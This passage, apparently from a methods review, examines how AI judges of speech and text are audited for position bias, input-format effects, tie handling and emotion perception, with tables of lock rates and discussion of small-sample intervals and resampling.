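A high q can overstate a judge's accuracy. The pairs on which its choice doesn't follow the slot are likely to be those where it detects the biggest difference, so it would probably be less accurate on the locked pairs, even without the slot's influence. Gemini's 0.83 is therefore not an estimate of how often it would be right on all 60 pairs.

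### The same judge on different tasks

The table gives L, g and q for five of the judges with concatenated clips. It omits Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, which had L = 1.00 and g = 0.50 on every task. The q values are calculated from rounded rates, so three came out just over 1 and are shown as 1.00. A dash means the judge made no consistent choices, or only one in GPT-Audio's case.

| Judge | Clean or noisy | Angry or neutral | Naturalness | Same speaker |
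|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.05 / 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.17 / 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.42 / 0.69 / 0.83 | 0.17 / 0.88 / 0.96 |
| GPT-Audio | 0.97 / 0.51 / – | 0.36 / 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.76 / 0.52 / 0.58 | 0.82 / 0.51 / 0.56 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.11 | 0.27 / 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.55 / 0.58 / 0.68 | 0.49 / 0.64 / 0.77 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 1.00 / 0.50 / – | 0.10 / 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.53 / 0.73 | 1.00 / 0.50 / – |
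| Voxtral-Small-24B | 0.60 / 0.60 / 0.75 | 0.47 / 0.60 / 0.69 | 0.87 / 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.80 / 0.51 / 0.55 |

Audio-Flamingo-3 picked the same slot in both orders for every clean–noisy pair, but it was right on 95% of trials with angry and neutral speech. An evaluator who used only the noise control would have rejected it as a judge of emotion, where it did best of the six judges, while one who used only the emotion control would have trusted it to compare speakers, where it again picked the same slot in both orders for every pair. The model of Zhang and colleagues could explain these results without assuming that slot bias changes between tasks. Audio-Flamingo-3 also named emotions from single clips better than any other judge in the audit, so its preference between an angry and a neutral clip may be strong enough to overcome the slot bias, while noise and speaker identity barely affect its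 preferences.

Qwen3-Omni-Instruct changed even more. Among its consistent choices, it picked the right clip every time on emotion but the wrong clip almost nine times out of ten on noise. The model is unlikely to be confusing the letters A and B, since that would have reversed its emotion verdicts too.

Qwen3-Omni-Thinking was the only judge that behaved the same on all four tasks. The others need a separate control for each attribute, and the two items in each pair should differ in that attribute. Park and colleagues similarly conclude that a single control would misdescribe a judge on another task.

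Their summary nevertheless groups the judges more firmly than the table allows. They describe Audio-Flamingo-3 as "fully locked", which is true for noise and speakers but not for emotion (0.10) or, strictly, for naturalness (0.87). They describe GPT-Audio as locked across all tasks, with L at or above 0.76, but its L on emotion was 0.36. They place Gemini-3-Flash in an "engaged" group whose lock remains low, but it picked the same slot on 42% of the naturalness pairs, which matters more than the group's name to a developer comparing the naturalness of two voices.

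Some of the q values are based on very few pairs. Audio-Flamingo-3 and Voxtral each made about eight consistent choices on naturalness, so the difference between 0.73 and 0.35 amounts to three pairs. All of these results depend on the input format, and some change when the judge receives the clips as separate files.

### Identical clips

When both clips are the same recording, a judge without a slot preference would choose A about half the time. Park and colleagues report each judge's slot-A rate on such pairs. This rate, p, also gives a baseline for L. A judge that did not distinguish between two different clips and chose slot A with probability p in each order would pick the same slot twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². The third column of the table gives this probability.

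| Judge | Slot-A rate on identical clips | Expected L if it hears no difference | Observed L on the four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.05–0.42 |
| GPT-Audio | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.36–0.97 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.27–0.55 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10–1.00 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.47–0.87 |

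GPT-Audio defaults to slot B, while the other locked judges default to A. Its observed L was 0.82 on speaker identity, the same as the expected value, and 0.76 on naturalness. GPT-Audio therefore responded to those pairs much as it did to two copies of one clip.

The baseline also helps interpret GPT-Audio's emotion result. GPT-Audio answers B nine times out of ten when it detects no difference, so its low L of 0.36 suggests that it responded to some difference between the angry and neutral clips, though not in a way that reliably led it to the angry one. Without the baseline, that L and a q of 0.56 would look like coin tossing. The baseline is rough because it assumes that the two answers are independent and that slot bias is the same on every task.

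A rate of 1.00 on identical clips shows the direction of a slot preference but not its strength. The clips don't differ, so even a slight preference for A can produce "A" every time. Audio-Flamingo-3 always chose A on identical clips but followed the slot on only 10% of emotion pairs.

Park and colleagues also argue that the slot-A rates show fixed slot preferences and not an effect of the prompt template, but the judges received the same prompts throughout, so the rates can't distinguish the two. For example, a judge might choose A because the instructions name it first. An evaluator could test this by renaming the slots or listing the options in reverse order without moving the clips.

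### Text judges

In text judging, the strongest recent evidence comes from pairs without a known answer, so separating slot preference from near ties takes some extra work. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges on where to put an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. The two versions in each pair contain the same answer and advertise the same product, but in different places. The judge answers six questions about the pair, such as which version reads more naturally, and can answer A, B or Tie. A verdict counts as an error if it doesn't reverse when the versions swap places, or if a tie doesn't remain a tie. The error rate averaged 31.4% over all the questions, and even the most stable judge, Grok-4.1, had a rate of 24.4%.

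These are close comparisons, so a high error rate was likely. What separates the judges is whether their inconsistent verdicts favor one slot. Each same-slot pair is either A twice or B twice, and each consistent pair contributes one A and one B. It follows that

(share of pairs locked to A) − (share locked to B) = 2·(slot-A rate) − 1

where the slot-A rate covers the real pairs in balanced order. If the inconsistency comes from guessing between near ties, the two shares should be about equal. The table applies this to the judges' overall preferences when the advertisement had a "sponsored" label. The last column is an estimate, since it ignores the few ties and assumes that the randomised order of the versions was balanced.

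| Judge | Swap error | Slot-A rate | Inconsistent pairs that went to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13.1% | 0.494 | about 55% |
| Kimi-K3 | 14.6% | 0.472 | about 69% |
| Grok-4.1 | 18.3% | 0.473 | about 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.1% | 0.416 | about 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1% | 0.372 | about 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 0.541 | about 37% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 33.0% | 0.386 | about 85% |
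| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.6% | 0.357 | about 86% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly favors whichever version comes second, which accounts for nearly all of its inconsistency. GPT-5.4's inconsistent verdicts were split almost evenly, as random choices between equally rated versions would be. The even split could also result from slot preferences that favor A on some pairs and B on others. People who judged the same pairs chose version A 50.8% of the time, so they had almost no slot preference.

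Zhang and colleagues counted how often three judges chose the first summary in both orders and how often they chose the second in both orders. The judges compared summaries of news articles, with sampling randomness turned off. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first on one. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The estimates of β were −2.35, −0.57 and −0.11, respectively. Since the slot adds 2β to the log-odds of choosing the first summary, Haiku would have to favor that summary's content by about 110 to 1 before it became more likely to choose it. For GPT-4o-mini the threshold is about 3 to 1.

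DeepSeek-V4-Flash is described as effectively unaffected by position because the range of plausible values for its β includes zero. But the counts suggest a small preference for the second slot. If both directions were equally likely, a split as uneven as 68 to 38 would occur only about once in 200 tries. This preference would rarely matter when one summary is clearly better, but it could decide close comparisons.

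### Does allowing ties solve the problem?

If near ties cause some of the inconsistency, it seems natural to let the judge answer "tie". Zhang and colleagues prove that no amount of A-or-B data can show how many ties there are. A judge that picks X half the time may have a real preference on every pair, or it may rate every pair as equal and choose at random. The July 2026 audit has the same limitation because its judges could answer only A or B.

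But judges don't necessarily use the Tie option. Ai and colleagues told their judges to choose Tie if the difference was minor, subjective or unclear. GPT-5.4 chose it in 0.4% of the overall comparisons with labelled advertisements, although its verdict depended on the order in 13.1% of them.

Frequent ties can also make swap error misleadingly low, since a judge that always answers "Tie" has a swap error of zero. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared versions of an answer with an unlabelled advertisement, its swap error was 12.3% when asked which version better preserved the answer's usefulness and 32.8% when asked which it preferred overall. It answered "Tie" to 91% of the usefulness questions and 2% of the overall ones. The lower swap error may be appropriate, since moving an advertisement hardly changes how useful the rest of the answer is, but it isn't evidence that Gemini discriminates better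 on usefulness. A positive control would expose excessive ties, because "Tie" is wrong when one candidate is clearly better.

### Consistent judges can still be wrong

Positive controls require known answers, but Feng and colleagues argue that evaluators can choose a judge without them. Across 13 judges, inconsistency under order swaps had a rank correlation with error rates of 0.80 on a set of deliberately misleading answers and 0.89 on RewardBench 2. An evaluator could therefore choose a judge by its consistency, and a full run costs under $7.

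Part of that correlation is built in, because when one candidate is better, a judge that picks the same slot in both orders must be wrong once. The 13 judges also range from small open models to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlation is a reasonable basis for a first selection among such different models, but it doesn't show that a particular consistent judge is right. For instance, Qwen3-Omni-Instruct consistently preferred the noisy clip on more than half of its pairs.

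JudgeSense shows that a judge can earn a perfect consistency score by always answering "A" when the evaluator does not balance the order. Bellibatlu designed it to test whether rewording the instructions changes a judge's verdict. Its score is the share of items on which two wordings produce the same answer, and two of its four tasks are pairwise. In the April 2026 release, eight of the nine judges answered "A" to every pairwise item under every wording and so scored a perfect 1.000. Bellibatlu took this as a sign of strong position bias and called the result degenerate.

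The correct candidate came first in every pair, so a judge that always recognised it and a judge that always chose the first candidate would both have answered "A" every time and scored perfectly. The data therefore could not show whether the judge was accurate or biased towards the first position.

The current release shows each pair in both orders. Bellibatlu writes that a judge that always answers "A" now scores 0.500 instead of 1.000, but this can only refer to accuracy. Agreement between wordings doesn't depend on which answer is right, so such a judge would still have an agreement score of 1.000. The current release exposes the shortcut by reporting accuracy separately. On the corrected task of choosing the more relevant passage, 24 of the 25 judges had agreement scores between 0.84 and 0.98. The exception, Claude Sonnet, scored 0.58, but it refused or gave malformed answers on nearly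 half of its trials.

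## Format contrasts: the same comparison presented in different ways

A format contrast gives a judge the same comparison in two formats, for example two clips joined into one audio stream and the same two clips as separate files. The right answer is the same in both. If the verdict changes more often between formats than between repeated runs of one format, the extra changes come from the format rather than the speech. The contrast can show which format is better only if the right answers are known.

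### Concatenated and native input

Manakul and colleagues compared the two kinds of input with GPT-4o-Audio. For native input, they introduced each file in the prompt ("Here is the first audio clip"). For concatenated input, they joined both clips into one file with an audible boundary between them and just asked the model to analyze "these audio clips", so the wording changed along with the audio. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns show how often the model chose the same slot in both orders, which they measured only with native input. The first two tasks have no slots because the model answers "match" or "no match".

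| Task | Native | Concatenated | First slot in both orders | Second slot in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pronunciation? | 46.0 | 66.0 | – | – |
| Same speaker? | 61.5 | 64.0 | – | – |
| Which is faster? | 46.9 | 54.2 | 1.1 | 49.2 |
| Better English speech (SOMOS) | 70.5 | 72.5 | 33.5 | 5.0 |
| Better Mandarin speech (TMHINTQ) | 70.5 | 70.5 | 32.5 | 6.0 |
| Better Thai speech (ThaiMOS) | 65.5 | 65.5 | 15.0 | 15.5 |

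Joining the clips helped a lot with pronunciation, somewhat with speaking rate, and little or not at all with the other four tasks. Manakul and colleagues suggest that the model compares clips more easily when it doesn't have to switch between text and audio. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why pronunciation improved so much more than the other tasks.

The judge's higher accuracy on the pronunciation task could also come from answering "match" more often. It compares a speech model's recordings with Wiktionary's, and the speech model probably pronounces most words correctly. If most of the 200 pairs match, answering "match" more often would raise accuracy. Reporting accuracy separately for matching and non-matching pairs would show whether the judge had become better at hearing the difference. The format also wasn't the only obstacle, since adding the written word to the prompt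 raised accuracy to 63.0% with the clips still separate.

The slot columns show a strong position bias with native input. On SOMOS, GPT-4o-Audio chose the same slot in both orders on 38.5% of pairs, even though Manakul and colleagues had kept only pairs whose average human ratings differed by more than one point out of five. It favored the first clip when asked about quality and the second when asked about speed, so its slot preference isn't fixed. On the Thai clips, the choices were split evenly between the slots, as guessing would produce.

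Park and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that audio models fall back on position when clips are concatenated, though its position-bias experiments used no concatenation. The study therefore shows that native input does not prevent position bias, but not whether concatenation reduces or worsens it.

Park and colleagues tested this in their July 2026 audit, using the two judges in their panel that they could run with native input. The table shows how the position-lock rate (L) and the gold-aligned rate (g) changed when the input went from concatenated to native.

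| Test | Gemini-3-Flash, L | Gemini-3-Flash, g | GPT-Audio, L | GPT-Audio, g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean or noisy | 0.05 → 0.20 | 0.98 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.39 |
| Angry or neutral | 0.17 → 0.21 | 0.92 → 0.90 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.34 |
| Naturalness | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.69 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.42 | 0.52 → 0.49 |
| Same speaker | 0.17 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 0.50 | 0.82 → 1.00 | 0.51 → 0.50 |

GPT-Audio's lock on clean and noisy clips fell from 0.97 with concatenated input to 0.61 with native input, but the share of its order-consistent choices that were right (q) was only about 0.22 with native input. With concatenated input, it picked the same slot on all but one of the 40 pairs. With native input, it was consistent on about 16 pairs and picked the noisy clip on about 12 of those.

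The emotion test has the same problem. GPT-Audio's lock rate, L, stayed at about 0.37 while q fell from 0.56 to about 0.25. Across the two tests, it was right on roughly 8 of 35 consistent choices, a score so low that guessing would produce it about once in 1,000 tries. The g values of 0.39 and 0.34 are low enough to suggest that the judge detects a difference but names the wrong clip, although Park and colleagues write that g stays near 0.5. The judge may be misinterpreting the question or confusing which file is A. Asking it to repeat the words of clip A, using clips with different sentences, would test the second explanation.

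Gemini-3-Flash showed the opposite effect on speaker identity. With concatenated input it was right on 88% of trials, but with native input it chose the same slot in both orders on all 100 triplets. Park and colleagues conclude that the format matters for one judge, GPT-Audio, and don't discuss the Gemini result, although it is the largest change in the table.

GPT-Audio also locked completely on the speaker test with native input, picking the same slot in both orders on every triplet. Because two judges from different companies reached exactly 1.00, a fault in the test setup is worth ruling out. On identical clips with native input, Gemini chose slot A 48% of the time and GPT-Audio 33%. If the judges had simply failed to detect the difference between voices and chosen at those rates, they would have picked the same slot in both orders on only 50% and 56% of triplets. This is also the only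 one of the four tests with three clips, so the judges may have misidentified the reference file, or one file may not have reached them. Until someone checks, the result is weak evidence of how these models compare voices.

Concatenated input gave a higher g in all eight comparisons, which fits the gains in the older study, but it only raised GPT-Audio from below chance to near chance. Neither format can be assumed safe, so a developer has to run the controls in the format the judge will use, and run them again if a new model version or interface changes how the judge receives the clips.

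### Separate scores or a direct choice

An evaluator can also ask the model to score each clip in a separate prompt and count the higher score as the preference. Manakul and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-Audio on the three speech-quality sets, counting ties as half right. Accuracy fell from 70.5% with direct comparison to 52.8% with separate scoring on the English clips, from 70.5% to 46.5% on the Mandarin clips, and from 65.5% to 51.5% on the Thai clips.

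The model received both recordings in each format, so a difference in the amount of audio can't explain the gap. The scores were very poor, with a mean squared error between 3.2 and 3.4, or a typical error of about 1.8 points on a five-point scale. A program that always answered 3 could do that badly only if nearly every clip had an average rating close to 1 or 5. In the loudness tests, direct comparisons also revealed some preferences that separate scores had missed, so coarse or badly calibrated scores seem to be a recurring weakness of the scoring format.

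### One recording or two

Miller and colleagues' counterfactual audits (August 2026) vary the number of recordings instead. In each item, a user says the same sentence in two tones that call for different replies, so a judge that always prefers the same reply is right on one recording and wrong on the other.

There are 189 such items. The sentences come from a collection designed to be emotionally neutral in wording, and a text-to-speech model speaks each one in two contrasting emotions:

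- anger and sadness (52 items)
- surprise and sadness (52)
- surprise and neutral (49)
- anger and surprise (36)

In the one-recording format, the judge hears one version of the sentence and chooses the better reply, which gives 378 trials. In the two-recording format, it hears both versions and both replies and must match each reply to a version, which gives 189 trials. Miller and colleagues call these formats pointwise and pairwise, although the judge has two replies to choose from in both. Guessing would score 50% in either format.

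The study has two further tests. In the perception probe, the judge says which of two named emotions fits the recording. In the response-mapping probe, the judge gets the transcript and the true emotion, but no audio, and picks a reply. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the eleven judges when the prompt told them to attend only to tone of voice.

| Judge | One recording | Two recordings | Names the emotion | Picks the reply when told the emotion |
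|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3 | 91.0 | 76.5 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7 | 83.1 | 77.2 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1 | 86.0 | 82.0 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0 | 74.0 | 73.5 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 55.9 | 59.0 | 92.6 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 53.2 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 83.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 25.7 points higher with two recordings than with one (95% interval 19.3 to 31.8). All four Gemini judges showed a clear gap. The other seven judges showed little or no gap, mostly because their accuracy was close to chance in both formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 86.0% is less certain because it covers only 93 of the 189 items. Without the instruction about tone, Gemini 3 Pro scored 55.2% with one recording and 84.3% with two.

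In everyday use, a judge receives only one recording of what the user said, with no contrasting version. Miller and colleagues point out that the two-recording score therefore overstates how well these judges would do in practice.

To check the items, five listeners each judged 50 trials in the one-recording format. Their accuracy ranged from 62% to 100%, and the lowest scores came from non-native speakers of English. One listener got every trial right, so a careful listener can do the task. Gemini 3 Pro's 65.3% falls within the listeners' range, so that score alone doesn't place the judge below every listener. The listeners didn't try the two-recording format, which they might also have found easier.

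Synthetic voices don't seem to explain the results. When Miller and colleagues replaced them with the human recordings from the original collection, each judge still succeeded and failed on mostly the same probes.

### Does a second recording simply add evidence?

Two recordings contain more information than one, so some improvement is expected even from a judge that works equally well in both formats. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, gives an estimate. Suppose that each recording gives the judge a noisy impression of the tone, and that the average impressions of the two tones lie d′ standard deviations apart. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the judge favors neither answer, then

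accuracy with one recording = Φ(d′/2)

accuracy with two recordings = Φ(d′/√2)

With two recordings, the judge can compare its impressions of them, which doubles the useful difference but increases the noise only by a factor of √2.

An accuracy of 65.3% with one recording implies a d′ of about 0.79, which predicts about 71% with two. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.0% with two, which corresponds to about 83% with one. The extra evidence therefore explains only a small part of the gap. This calculation, which Miller and colleagues don't make, assumes equal noise for both tones.

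It also assumes that the judge has no preference between the replies, which may be the assumption that fails. A judge might prefer one reply regardless of tone because it is more helpful or fits the words more closely. With one recording, that preference can outweigh the tone. With two, the judge has to match each reply to a different recording, so the preference doesn't favor either pairing.

The preference wouldn't have to be extreme. A judge with the sensitivity implied by 91.0% would average 65% if its preference for one reply in each pair were about one and a half times as strong as the average evidence from the tone. It would be right on 99% of the recordings where its preferred reply is correct and on 31% of the others.

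To check whether the replies were equally good, Miller and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each one from 1 to 5. They concluded that the pairs were balanced. But the median difference was zero only for helpfulness and specificity. It was one point for relevance and naturalness, so a judge could easily prefer one reply for its quality. This preference could be particularly strong when one of the emotions is "neutral", because the sentence is neutral in wording and the reply to a neutral speaker may look more relevant from the text alone.

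The existing trials could show which explanation is right, since every sentence appears in both tones. If weak hearing with no preference caused the 65.3%, Gemini 3 Pro would choose the same reply for both recordings on about 45% of items. If a preference of the size just described caused it, the figure would be about 68%. An evaluator could also measure the preference directly by asking the judge to choose a reply from the transcript alone.

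The perception probe provides further evidence that the judges detect more in the audio than their one-recording verdicts suggest. The next table applies the formula separately to the accuracy of those verdicts and to the judges' accuracy in naming the emotion.

| Judge | Predicted from the one-recording verdict | Predicted from naming the emotion | Observed with two recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
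| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 85% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 85% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 90% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 81% | 74.0% |

The perception probe's predictions are much closer. These judges are about as accurate with two recordings as their ability to recognize the emotion would suggest, and less accurate than that with one.

A staged version of the task also improved accuracy. Miller and colleagues wrote the emotion each judge had named in the perception probe next to the transcript, then asked the judge to choose a reply from the text. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 74.3%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 58.7% to 77.0%. The judge had heard only one recording, so accuracy can improve without a second. But the perception probe names the two possible emotions, which the ordinary one-recording prompt doesn't. Part of the benefit in both formats may come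 from learning which contrast matters.

### Eight outcomes from three tests

For each trial, Miller and colleagues combine the results of the perception probe, the response-mapping probe and the one-recording judgment. Each result can be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes.

| Names the emotion | Picks the reply when told the emotion | Judges the recording correctly | Miller and colleagues' term |
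|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Full-stack failure |
| No | Yes | No | Perception bottleneck |
| Yes | No | No | Response-mapping bottleneck |
| Yes | Yes | No | Potemkin failure |
| No | No | Yes | Accidental success |
| No | Yes | Yes | Perception shortcut |
| Yes | No | Yes | Response-mapping shortcut |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Reliable integrated judgment |

The outcomes distinguish judges that accuracy alone would not. In a Potemkin failure, the judge passes both probes but still gives the wrong verdict. These failures made up 26% of trials for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25% for Gemini 3 Flash and 19% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o's errors came more often from the perception bottleneck.

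A single trial can't establish what the row names suggest, because each test has only two possible answers. A judge that guessed every answer would land in each row 12.5% of the time, including the row for reliable judgment. GPT-4o landed in that row on 37% of trials, even though only 53.8% of its verdicts were right. If its three results had been independent, the expected share would have been 29%.

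Guessing also inflates the Potemkin count. Gemini 3 Pro named the wrong emotion on 23.5% of trials. If it guessed whenever it couldn't detect the emotion, it must have guessed correctly on about as many others. Its verdict on those trials would also be a guess, and wrong about half the time. This could account for about 11 of the 19 percentage points of Potemkin failures. In the other 8 or so, the judge would have detected the emotion and could identify the right reply, but didn't choose it. Evaluators can reduce this inflation by repeating each probe and counting a pass only if the judge is right every time.

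The probe results still help predict whether the verdict is correct. The published figures imply that Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on nearly 60% of the trials where it failed at least one probe, compared with 26% of those where it passed both.

### When the change of tone matters

The same study includes a harder test with 500 pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair have the same words up to the assistant's final reply, but the user's mood changes at a different point in each. In one example, the assistant can't find an inexpensive seafood restaurant and later gives mixed information about whether a guest house's bathrooms are clean. The user sounds frazzled from the failed restaurant search onward in the first version, and only at the end in the second. The right final reply apologizes for the restaurant search in the first version and for the unclear bathroom information in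 the second.

This design replaced an earlier one whose items turned out not to require the full conversation. Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.6% on those items with the whole conversation and 75.4% with only the user's last turn.

Given one version at a time, all eleven judges scored between 48.3% and 54.5% on the new items, even with a hint to track when the mood changed. Five listeners scored between 88% and 92% in the same format. Given both versions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 79.4% with a hint but only 53.6% without one. Unlike the single-version hint, this one also said that the change happened at different points, so some of the improvement may come from that extra information.

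Errors in perceiving the audio can't fully explain the low scores. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right reply for only 69.2% of single conversations even when it was given the transcript with the correct emotion written beside every turn. It did better when it heard both versions of a conversation and had to infer the emotions from the audio. Presenting both versions may help a judge identify which event the reply should address, and it again forces the judge to use each reply once.

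## Sample sizes, reading the results and remedies

An evaluator learns more by running all the probes as one audit, in a fixed order, than by running just one. Before running them, the evaluator writes down the attribute being judged, the source that has authority when a recording, a label and an answer key disagree, and the verdict a valid judge would give on each probe. They should also decide how large an effect must be to matter. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran twelve bias tests on fifteen text judges and set this threshold at 5 wrong reactions per 100 prompts beyond those expected by chance.

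The evaluator should next run a baseline using the deployed prompt with the recording but without any label, blueprint or hint. For a text judge, the baseline is the candidates alone. The evaluator should send each baseline prompt twice, because some verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated. If accuracy is no better than guessing, they should try another input format or another judge before continuing.

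The baseline should also include a run on transcripts alone. In *StanceBench*, Wang, Thebaud and colleagues (2026) had five models judge attitudes such as warmth and dominance in acted conversations. They measured how well the scores separated opposite attitudes, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. On sincerity, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.71 from the audio and 0.63 from transcripts. On staying calm in a conflict, it scored 0.62 from the audio and 0.67 from transcripts, so the audio didn't measurably help there.

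The probe then has to match the protocol. Park and colleagues recommend the pairings in the last three rows of this table.

| Protocol | Probe | Main figures to report |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, audio only | Change one irrelevant property, or set the words against the tone | Change in score; share of verdicts that follow the words |
| Blueprint | False specialist label, with and without the recording | Share of verdicts that repeat the label |
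| Reference label | The same false label at each placement | Follow rate, minus the rate without a label |
| Pairwise | Pairs with a known answer, in both orders and both input formats | Lock rate (L), gold-aligned rate (g), and share of order-consistent choices that are right (q) |

In pairwise tests of other cues, the evaluator should attach the cue to each candidate in turn. A judge that rewards fake citations makes more errors when the citation is on the worse answer, and one that penalizes them makes more errors when the citation is on the better answer. Lukassen and colleagues tested both placements. They also added a neutral note, "software engineer", to measure the effect of attaching any identity at all.

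The results table needs a separate row for each combination of judge, protocol and attribute, because an average over attributes can hide large differences between them. In StanceBench, reversing the order of the two answer options changed 1% of Qwen2.5-Omni's verdicts on assertiveness and 22% of its verdicts on conflict.

### What small samples allow

The July 2026 audit used between 30 and 100 items for each pairwise test, and Park and colleagues report the rates without intervals. Gemini-3-Flash chose the same slot in both orders on 5 of the 30 angry–neutral pairs. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions in small samples, gives the range of underlying rates that fit such a count. For an observed proportion p in n items, the 95% limits are

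[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For 5 locks in 30 pairs, the Wilson limits are about 7% and 34%, so Gemini's true lock rate could be less than half the published 17%, or double it. The simpler formula p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n) fails when p is near 0 or 1. For a judge that locked on all 30 pairs, it gives both limits as 100%, while the Wilson limits are 89% and 100%.

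| Number of pairs | 95% interval if 20% of the pairs lock | Upper limit if none of them lock |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10–37% | 11% |
| 60 | 12–32% | 6% |
| 100 | 13–29% | 4% |
| 400 | 16–24% | 1% |

A high lock rate leaves few pairs for checking whether the judge's preferences are right. Audio-Flamingo-3 and Voxtral both had a lock rate of 0.87 on the 60 naturalness pairs, which left each with roughly 8 order-consistent choices. Audio-Flamingo-3 was right on about 6 of them and Voxtral on about 3. The intervals for their accuracy, 41–93% and 14–69%, are too wide to show which judge is better or whether either beats guessing. At that lock rate, an evaluator would need about 385 pairs to get 50 usable ones.

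Large audits also produce some striking results by chance. The placement sweep has 48 follow rates, one for each combination of six judges, four placements and two attributes. If no judge responded to the labels, about two of the 48 would still differ from the expected rate at the 5% significance level. Lukassen and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false positives among their significant results to 5%.

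### Resampling by item

Sixty pairs judged in two orders give 120 trials, but the trials aren't independent. If a judge never locks, it picks the same clip both times, so the second order adds nothing to the estimate of its accuracy. Treating the trials as independent would make the interval for that accuracy too narrow by a factor of √2. If a judge always locks, g is 0.5 in every sample, but treating the trials as independent would give an interval of 41–59% for g.

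Resampling by item avoids both errors. The evaluator draws 60 pairs at random from the 60, allowing repeats, and keeps the two orders of each pair together. They recompute L, g and q from each draw and repeat this many times (Lukassen and colleagues use 10,000 draws). The 95% interval is the middle 95% of the results. Huo and colleagues also resampled items in their loudness audit, after averaging the two orders.

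Repeated runs of an item and the four placements of its label should also stay together in resampling. Clips by one speaker may resemble each other too. The audit's 240 emotional clips come from a corpus with only 24 actors, so resampling actors would be safer there. To compare two judges on the same clips, the evaluator should calculate the difference within each resample. The method fails when every item gives the same result, because resampling 30 locked pairs always produces 30 locked pairs. The Wilson interval is better in that case.

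For an invariance probe, the evaluator also has to subtract the changes that happen anyway:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the probe − share changed by repeating the prompt

Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased on a test only if the lower end of the interval for the excess is above 0.05. With 30 pairs and a judge that never changes its verdict on repetition, this would take four changed verdicts (13%) by the Wilson formula. The excess can slightly understate a bias, because a random change sometimes reverses a change caused by the cue.

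### Unusable outputs

Outputs without a verdict need their own column. Suppose 100 clips carry a false label, and the judge repeats the label on 30, names another emotion on 30 and returns nothing usable on 40. The follow rate is 0.30 if unusable outputs count as not following and 0.50 if the evaluator drops them. If the judge had answered every time, the rate could have been anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70. Readers can work out these figures only if the evaluator reports all three counts.

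In StanceBench, which required answers in a fixed format, OpenAI's gpt-audio failed on at most 0.5% of conversations for any attribute, while Qwen2.5-Omni failed on up to 30% and Kimi-Audio on up to 44%. Wang and colleagues compared the judges only on conversations that all five had completed. This scores every judge on the same conversations, but failures by the least reliable judge largely determine which ones are included. They also removed conversations in which a judge changed more than 20% of its verdicts when the options were reordered, so the scores describe each judge on conversations where its verdicts were fairly stable.

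Failures can be negligible for text judges. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) recorded them separately and found 35 across four judges, which was less than 0.04% of outputs.

The pairwise results of the July 2026 audit have no such column, although some outputs are probably missing. GPT-Audio's lock rate on the 30 angry–neutral pairs is 0.36, but 10 of 30 pairs would give 0.33 and 11 of 30 would give 0.37. A count of 10 out of 28 would match the published rate. Pair counts reconstructed from the published rates are therefore approximate.

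### What repeated runs can show

When Park and colleagues repeated the blueprint tests with different random seeds, accuracy varied by at most 0.038, or about 9 clips in 240. A majority vote over five runs changed accuracy by at most 0.008, or about 2 clips. They report no such check for the placement sweep or the pairwise tests.

The choice of clips is a larger source of uncertainty than the variation between runs, and repeating the runs on the same clips doesn't measure it. Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy of 47% from audio has an interval of about 41–53%, more than three times as wide as the largest range across seeds.

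Repeated sampling also can't remove a systematic bias. Suppose a judge repeats a false label on a clip in 90% of runs and gives the right answer in the rest. A majority vote over five runs will repeat the label 99% of the time, because voting favors the answer the judge gives most often. Voting helps only where the judge follows the shortcut in fewer than half of its runs. At 30%, for example, it reduces the rate to 16%.

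### Removing the cue

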